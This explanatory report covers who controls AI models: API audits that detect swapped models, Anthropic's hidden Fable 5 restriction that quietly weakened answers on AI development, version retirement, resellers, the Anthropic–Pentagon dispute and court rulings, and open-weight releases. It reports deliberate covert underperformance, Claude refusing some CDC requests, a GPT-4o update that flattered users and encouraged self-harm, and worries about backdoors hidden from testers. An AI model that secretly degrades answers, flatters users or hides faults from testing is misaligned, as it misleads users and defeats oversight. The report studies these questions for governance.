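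*API-TAIL* tried this on 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. It then simulated hosts that replaced a tenth of their answers, about 20 per audit of 200 requests. The test caught them at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, at a cost of under 16 cents per audit. Two earlier tests, calibrated in the same way, caught none. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is one of the more plausible substitutions. There, *API-TAIL* caught none of the hosts that replaced a tenth of their answers and only 7 per cent of those that replaced a quarter.

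These tests are also of little use for checking the developer of a closed model. *API-TAIL* requires the weights, while *KBF* and *AgentProv* require a trusted copy of the service for comparison, which only the developer can supply. The tests can therefore expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that alters its own product. The two monitoring methods compare a service with its own past, so they can detect changes the developer makes, but they show only that something has changed.

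### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that classifiers would divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened and that it affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, API customers received a labelled refusal by default and had to set up the switch to another model themselves.

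The diversion greatly reduced the help customers could get with hacking. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, although it has the same weights as the far stronger Mythos 5. A customer who judged the service by its weights alone would have overestimated it.

Anthropic treated a fourth subject, the development of advanced AI models, differently. Fable 5 would still answer requests about it, but less well, and the user would not know. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original wording, which listed methods such as modifying the prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

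The policy appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections from both AI safety experts and critics of closed models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason.

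Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Hiding the restriction presumably made it harder to evade, since people who see a block know to rephrase their request. But it also meant that a researcher with a legitimate question could receive a deliberately poor answer and act on it.

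Outside testing would almost certainly have missed the practice. It affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a random sample of 200 requests would include an affected one about 6 per cent of the time, and a single weak answer would not show that the practice existed. Customers could object because Anthropic had told them about it.

### Version pinning and retirement

Customers try to avoid unexpected changes to a model by pinning a version. A name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 includes a release date and implies that the model behind it will stay the same, whereas a general name may later point to a newer version. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team note that software developers rely on pinned versions to avoid unexpected faults, and researchers rely on them to repeat experiments. Regulators may assess a model once and assume that the API will continue to serve it.

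The developer can keep its promise about the weights and still change the filters around them. After a US government order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, Anthropic brought the same model back with a new classifier that blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A software firm that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again, even though its name had not changed.

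Pinned versions also expire. Old models take up computing capacity, so developers announce dates for retiring them. Requests to the old name may then return an error or, as happened at Together AI, go to a replacement. An error interrupts the service but alerts the customer, while a redirect keeps the service running on a model the customer may never have tested.

Suppose the insurer tested its assistant on 1,000 past claims and used the errors it found to decide which kinds of claim a person should always review. Those results apply to one model with one system prompt. A newer model might make fewer mistakes overall but make them on claims the old one handled well, so the insurer would send the wrong cases to its staff. The insurer can reuse the 1,000 claims and their correct answers, but it has to run the tests again, and perhaps rewrite the prompt, before the developer retires the old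 model. A contract can require the developer to give notice, but the developer usually decides when to retire the model.

The insurer also loses the ability to investigate old decisions once the developer retires a closed model. If a policyholder disputes an answer from last spring, the insurer can read it in the logs but can't change one detail of the question and ask the same model again to see whether that detail mattered. Only the developer could run that test, and only if it had kept the weights and was willing to use them.

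A deployer that lets Anthropic choose the fallback model has a smaller version of the same problem, because the model that answers its blocked requests may change whenever Anthropic changes its recommendation. A deployer that names the fallback models itself avoids this and can test each one in advance.

### Buying through other companies

The insurer may not deal directly with the developer. It might buy its assistant from a software firm, which gets the model through a cloud company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces such relationships using more than 13,000 public documents. In one example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. In another, IBM rented models from OpenAI when its clients' applications needed larger ones. The map relies on public sources, so it leaves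 out private deals.

The developer's rules can still apply when a customer buys access through a reseller. AWS resells models through its Bedrock service, and its documentation gives an example in which a refused request to Fable 5 returns a message saying it was blocked under Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also covers resold access, so a customer can't avoid the developer's filters or logging by buying from someone else.

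However, the developer's features don't always come with the model. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, warned that automatic switching to another Claude model worked only on Anthropic's own API. The cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft ignored the setting, so the same request could get an answer through one seller and a refusal through another. Anthropic has since extended the feature to a version of Claude that it manages on Google's cloud.

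Each additional company in the chain can suspend the service, change a setting or fail to pass on a warning. If a developer announces a model's retirement date, the software firm may learn of it months before the insurer, which may not know which model it is using. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a longer chain tends to lower the insurer's *E*, its chance of knowing the relevant facts, while the insurer still answers to its policyholders.

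Intermediaries can also help. A software firm with contracts for several models can move its customers to another model when one fails, and a large cloud company has more bargaining power with a developer than an insurer does. Whether the insurer benefits depends on what its contract requires the software firm to do.

### Whether customers can leave

One reply is that customers have plenty of practical control as long as they can switch to another developer. A company that rents servers from Amazon doesn't own them, but it can do nearly anything it likes with them, because Amazon needs the revenue. A developer that degraded its models or cut off customers without good reason would likewise lose business. Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5 supports this, since it came within about a day of the complaints.

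Customers also have more choice than they did in early 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized suppliers to about five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent, though the four largest suppliers still had 81 per cent between them.

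Large organisations have fewer suppliers in practice. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 40, 27 and 21 per cent of business spending on language models in 2025. Their combined share was 88 per cent, up from 69 per cent in 2023. The ranking changed a great deal, with OpenAI falling from 50 per cent, but spending moved mostly within a small group of suppliers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that a few suppliers dominated certain uses on OpenRouter in 2025, including programming, translation and legal and health-related tasks.

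Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration in the wider AI industry is rising, but their evidence is harder to interpret. They count relationships between companies rather than sales. They also found a rise in the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the measured concentration, which points to falling concentration.

Only 11 per cent of business teams changed supplier in a year, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Businesses tend to add suppliers rather than replace them. Many may be satisfied with the suppliers they have, and a firm that already uses two can move work between them fairly quickly, so these figures don't prove that customers are trapped.

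The direct cost of moving a conversation to another supplier can look high but is mostly temporary. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the price of continuing a long conversation with a supplier that had stored it in processed form, and therefore charged less, with the price of sending it to a new supplier for the first time. At 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), moving cost about 26 times as much. But the new supplier was still 44 per cent cheaper than the old one would have been without the stored copy, so the extra cost came from losing the old supplier's discount. The study covered only one pair of suppliers.

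Customers who switch suppliers also face obstacles that don't appear on the bill. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated chat history, connections to other software, and the permissions and credentials attached to them, and concludes that these slow customers down but don't stop them from leaving when the savings are large enough. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) predicts that such obstacles will matter more as models get cheaper, because suppliers can profit from stored memory and proprietary interfaces instead. Shared technical standards for connecting tools help, but they don't move a customer's stored data. The insurer would also have to repeat its tests on the new model, just as it would if the old one were retired.

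Being able to leave protects customers best against problems they can see, such as higher prices, frequent refusals or an announced policy. It protects them much less against unannounced changes, because customers who don't notice a change have no reason to leave. Switching to another developer of closed models also gives them no more control, since that developer will still keep the weights, set the filters and choose the retirement dates.

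Hosted open-weight models are a partial exception. *API-TAIL* found 17 ordinary endpoints for a single model, Qwen3.8-27B, so a customer unhappy with one host could move to another and keep the same model and much of its earlier testing. The customer would still need to check what the host was serving, since nearly all the changes that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team detected were in hosted open-weight models. But it can do this itself by downloading the weights and comparing the hosted model against them.

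## A copy installed on the customer's systems: Claude at the Pentagon

A closed model can also run on the customer's own systems. After handing over a copy, the developer cannot change it remotely, read the requests or switch it off. The customer avoids most of the surprises that come with API access but still depends on the developer for the next version. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, brought this arrangement before two federal courts. One found that Anthropic had no means of interfering with the copies the military was using. The other held that the way Anthropic trains Claude helped to justify excluding it.

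### Who could do what

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through partner companies. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California, described the arrangement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on facts that neither side disputed.

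Anthropic's part ended when it provided the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that contracts with the government directly. The installed model's weights did not change with use. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the copy, or see what anyone typed into it. It also could not patch Claude like an ordinary program. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, and the Pentagon had to install it in place of the old one.

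Claude Gov also lacked the filters that can block requests to the commercial product. It had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. The only remaining limits were a usage policy and whatever restrictions Anthropic had trained into the weights before delivery. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

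The policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If an officer had broken either rule, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else. It could then have complained, sued or withheld future models, but the installed copy would have kept working.

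The Pentagon and its contractors could run Claude, stop it, monitor its traffic, decide who used it and build it into other products. They also decided whether to accept a new version. Before approving one, the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested its security and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responded to their feedback but neither ran nor supervised the tests.

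Of the five means of control, only training stayed with Anthropic. The Pentagon could keep an old version or reject a new one, but it could not make the next Claude itself. Each copy also kept the effects of the training Anthropic had already done. A model that refuses a task because of its training will still refuse it when disconnected from the developer.

Claude had refused some government requests before. In 2025 it declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result, or that it thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

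### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

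Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess the military's operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

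A more reliable model would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but not the objection about gaps in surveillance law. It might strengthen the latter, since a better model could watch more people. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose, an objection that does not depend on how well the model performs.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on its terms.

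Michael had in mind a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to the Pentagon it meant that an officer in the middle of an operation might have to wait for a company's permission.

The distrust grew in January, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeal, uses press accounts in the court record to identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Lin noted that the record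 did not show what had worried the executive, and that before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The Pentagon's worry is only partly about a technical kill switch. A commander who plans around Claude also needs to know that the contract permits the mission and that the contractor running the software won't hesitate over it. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal. Thayer wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

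But the Pentagon had worked under tighter restrictions for about two years without treating them as a danger. During that time it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The two sides could also have reduced uncertainty about the contract by writing a clearer one, and they were still exchanging drafts in early March.

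### The two designations

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They make more sense as a demand for control, since either would stop Anthropic from setting terms for the military.

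Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had no statutory basis.

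The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also raised the possibility of hidden biases, backdoors (concealed ways into a system) and "drift", by which he meant that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252 covers military systems used for national security, and Anthropic contested the designation under it before Lin. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

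### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the section 3252 designation. Michael's memo had stressed most the danger that Anthropic would interfere in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic did not have the access it would have needed to do that. The government produced no evidence of such access and stopped defending the claim.

Its lawyers argued instead that, because AI models are opaque, a later version of Claude might contain a change that nobody at the Pentagon could detect. They said Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" the model to reflect its own moral and policy views. Lin answered that the Pentagon tested each version for its intended uses and had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The Pentagon also chose when to install a new version, so its concern about future models was not an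 emergency.

That rebuts the government's evidence more fully than it rules out the risk. Testers can easily miss a rare fault, as they would probably have missed Fable 5's hidden restriction, and they would not find a fault planted to appear only in a situation they never imitated. But the same is true of every other supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difficulty of testing is a better reason for the Pentagon to test all its suppliers' models carefully than to single out one supplier.

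Section 3252 applies where "an adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously build an unwanted function into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and held that a company does not become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term. Many suppliers of defence software could slip something unwanted into an update. In Lin's view, Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and aired its disagreement in public.

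The ruling also rested on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Given that chance, Anthropic could readily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how installed copies work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

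### The appeal ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to "deny" or disrupt its use, among other things. Section 3252 uses "an adversary" instead of "any person" and "subvert" instead of "manipulate".

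The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association. It read "deny" to mean only declining to grant or allow something. The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they were irrelevant under these definitions because the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

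Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that in training it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. These restrictions had stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests more than once. After the dispute over the overseas operation, the Pentagon was also unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Lin had seen similar incidents as a solved problem with a commercial product and a question that led to nothing.

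Anthropic had told the appeals court in April that it had no access to Claude after deployment and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the later pages of the opinion, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

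An installed copy never changes, so an army that froze its model in 2024 would be safe from a hostile update by the developer but would miss every later improvement. The government's own conduct supports the majority on this point. In April, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. News reports cited by the Northern District of California said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin took these contacts as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage, but they are also a sign that it badly wanted the next version.

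The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept doing business with it. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause, rather than the advocacy. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history, because the restrictions had been in place for about two years and the threats came only after the quarrel became public.

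The government said in a filing before Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights, which counts against the majority's account. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment merely by signing. The filing also shows a limit of the "all lawful uses" clause the Pentagon was asking for, which would have settled what the military was permitted to do with Claude but left Anthropic to train the next model.

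On procedure, the majority held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless. Anthropic received the Pentagon's supporting documents on 19 March and responded, but on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not address the free speech question. At the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported, she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness". In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" by looking at the words beside it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". From those words and the Act's history, she concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her. A contractor that openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes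 does not fit that description.

Henderson also objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

This objection is stronger because all developers train their models to do some things and refuse others, so under a neutral definition they all "manipulate" their products. The definition then covers almost every developer, which leaves the Secretary to decide whom to designate. The Act requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the majority reviewed that finding with considerable deference and accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break".

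The majority's reading has some support in the text, since the Act applies to "any person" and attaches "maliciously" to only one of its verbs. Judges can reasonably differ on whether "sabotage" should narrow the meaning of a word as broad as "manipulate".

### The running copy and its successors

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. The majority's answer about training also did not depend on Anthropic being able to access an installed copy. Lin gave most weight to the copy already running, which Anthropic could not access, while the appeals court gave more weight to its replacements, which only Anthropic could make.

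Lin did consider those later versions and answered that the Pentagon could refuse to install them. That power lets the Pentagon block a change it dislikes but not obtain one it wants. Anthropic likewise could decline to train a model for a certain use but could not make the Pentagon install what it did train. Control over later versions was therefore joint in Means's sense, because each side held a power that the other had to take into account.

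How much Anthropic's share mattered depended on the alternatives to Claude. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If so, it could replace an ageing Claude with another company's newest model. If Claude was hard to replace, Anthropic had more leverage, and the Pentagon had more reason to worry about that leverage. Switching to another closed model would still have left the Pentagon dependent on a developer, even one that had signed the clause.

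### Removing Claude

Anyone in charge of the machines can stop an installed model almost at once, but the Pentagon allowed 180 days. On 5 March its chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within that period, and to extend the ban to current and future contracts. Hegseth's announcement said Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

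Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. At the Department of Homeland Security, managers asked for firewall blocks. An agency whose staff use Claude to help with their work can block it and let them do the work another way.

Military contractors had a harder task, because some had built Claude into their products or used it to make them. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance for cases where "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded into their offerings", and that some would have to re-engineer those products. A contractor can delete its copy of Claude in an afternoon but may have no record of which parts of a large program Claude helped to write.

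The government's lawyers narrowed the ban in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists their assurances that, under section 3252, contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately instructed them not to. On this account, the ban was meant to keep Anthropic out of the supply chain as a formal subcontractor, which is much easier to check than whether anyone used Claude in doing the work.

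Under the 2018 Act, the appeals court treated the difficulty of tracing Claude as a reason to exclude it completely. The alternative, in words Bot Mutiny quotes, was "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor, which would involve delay and expense.

Court orders complicated the timetable. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Yet on 27 August, 175 days after the removal memo, she referred to "the version of Anthropic's tools currently in use".

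The Pentagon had complete control over whether its copies of Claude ran, but found it hard to stop using them. The more work an organisation builds around a model, the more it loses by shutting the model down, even if nobody outside can prevent the shutdown.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the wider complaint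 is that American companies risk punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands.

The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the other judges could draw on the argument in Henderson's dissent. Unless the court changes its decision, the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

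## Open-weight release: control passes with the copy

The Pentagon could run and stop its copies of Claude but could not retrain them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has the hardware can run, stop and retrain it.

The Chinese company Moonshot first offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, on 24 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gave 4 November as the deadline for publishing the full weights. During those eleven days, Moonshot could have retrained the model, banned a user or shut the service down, and users would have had no other copy to use. It can still do these things, but only on its own servers.

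### From one file to a family of models

Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The model's page lists 2.8 trillion weights, the company's own licence and a few lines of code for running the model. Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy, which works without a key from Moonshot or a connection to it.

People then change their copies. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on smaller machines, usually with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a task, a language or a style. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. A third party may also host the model on its own computers and sell API access, so the customer never handles the file.

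Each altered version can become the starting point for another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these lines of descent across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's weights, 13 by compression and five by fine-tuning. Only two of those 18 had descendants, and the other 128 derivatives came from IBM's model through somebody else's version. Some families are far larger.

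Altered versions account for much of what people download. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models received 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further large-scale training 16 per cent, and compressed ones 4 per cent. Some of these models come from the original developer, since companies often publish both a base model and their own fine-tuned version. But 7 per cent of downloads went to models that had been altered at least twice.

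Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 942 million downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026 and 476 million of Meta's Llama models. In February, 69 per cent of new derivative models were based on Qwen. Download counts measure popularity better than use. An automated test that fetches the same file every night adds a download each time, while a bank that serves its whole staff from one downloaded copy adds only one.

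### What the developer loses and what it keeps

The developer loses control over who may use the model more completely than it loses the other four means of control. It can ask people to register before they download, but it cannot stop a registered user from passing the file on.

Moonshot also cannot see what happens on other people's copies. It can log requests to its own API, but for copies run elsewhere it has little more than a download count, and it cannot tell from that what the model is doing or for whom.

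While the developer held the only copy of the model, it could stop the model by shutting down its own machines. It never had the power to stop a model on someone else's computer, and it did not need that power until others had copies.

Control over configuration is divided in a similar way. Under API access, the deployer already chose its own tools and permissions, but every request still passed through the developer's filters. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider publishing filters valuable for people who want to use them.

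The developer can still train the model, but so can everyone else, and the developer's new version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

After releasing the weights, the developer keeps the model's name, its licence and a lead in making the next version. The name helps people find the original among thousands of variants, and trademark law may let the developer object when somebody passes off an altered model as the developer's own. The licence sets terms for everyone who accepts it, though it is doubtful how far a court would enforce them. The lead is probably worth the most, because users who want a better model have a reason to come back.

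Even so, old versions stay in use for a long time. Lambert and Brand found that about a tenth of new derivatives were still built on Llama models after a year in which Meta had released few models.

### Why nobody can recall a release

When a carmaker recalls a fault, each repair leaves one fewer faulty car on the road. Recalling model weights is different because anyone with a remaining copy can make unlimited others. Even if a recall reached 99 per cent of the copies, the model would be as available as before to anyone who knew where to find one of the rest.

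Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, which now has more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If testers found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could take down its page and publish a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

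Open-source projects have the same problem and handle it fairly well. *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, describes how Drupal's security team prepares a fix in private, publishes it with a warning and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because most site owners want to keep intruders out. A business running a faulty model would also want the correction, but someone who downloaded the model for its dangerous abilities would have reason to keep the old copy.

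Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The companies that released the originals can condemn this and help the police, but they cannot switch off the altered models.

Removing a model from public sites makes it harder to find, and a large model is also harder to spread. The original Llama was small enough to spread among hobbyists within days. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, according to a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Few people can store such a file, and fewer can run it. If the main hosts dropped the model, casual use would probably fall sharply, but a well-funded group with its own copy and machines would be unaffected.

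The developer can therefore correct a mistake for everyone only before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards while it still holds the only copy. Moonshot followed this pattern, but its eleven days left little time to find a fault and retrain a model of that size.

### How licence terms disappear

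A developer that cannot stop people from using its released model may still hope that they will follow its rules. More developers now write such rules into their licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from models whose licences allow any use.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether terms of this kind reach the end of the chain. The study traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model to an application on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and recorded which licence, if any, the publisher had declared at each link. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence.

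Among the chains with a declared licence at every link, licences written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, carried over from the model to the application only 4.2 per cent of the time. Most of the rest turned into permissive licences, which allow nearly any use. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, bans certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence had dropped that licence label. Permissive licences, by contrast, carried over from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time.

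An earlier count of the same kind, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), put the survival rate for AI-specific licences even lower, at 0.4 per cent. Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models also tended to move from restrictive licences to freer ones, sometimes against the terms of the original licence. The researchers call this counter-intuitive and suggest that a preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences.

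These numbers overstate actual rule-breaking. A programmer who writes forty lines that call StarCoder may put a permissive licence on those lines without claiming to change StarCoder's own terms. Jewitt and colleagues recorded labels, not the full legal texts, and could trace only the 7.1 per cent of Hugging Face models whose publishers declare their training data. Their figures are better evidence of what downstream users can see. Someone who finds one of those 314 applications would see a label that allows almost any use, and would have to look up the model to find its restrictions.

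Other information also gets lost as models are passed on and modified. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no documentation page, and descriptions tended to get shorter and more automated with each generation. An insurer that picks a model four generations from the original may not know who changed it, what data they used, or whether anyone added a hidden fault.

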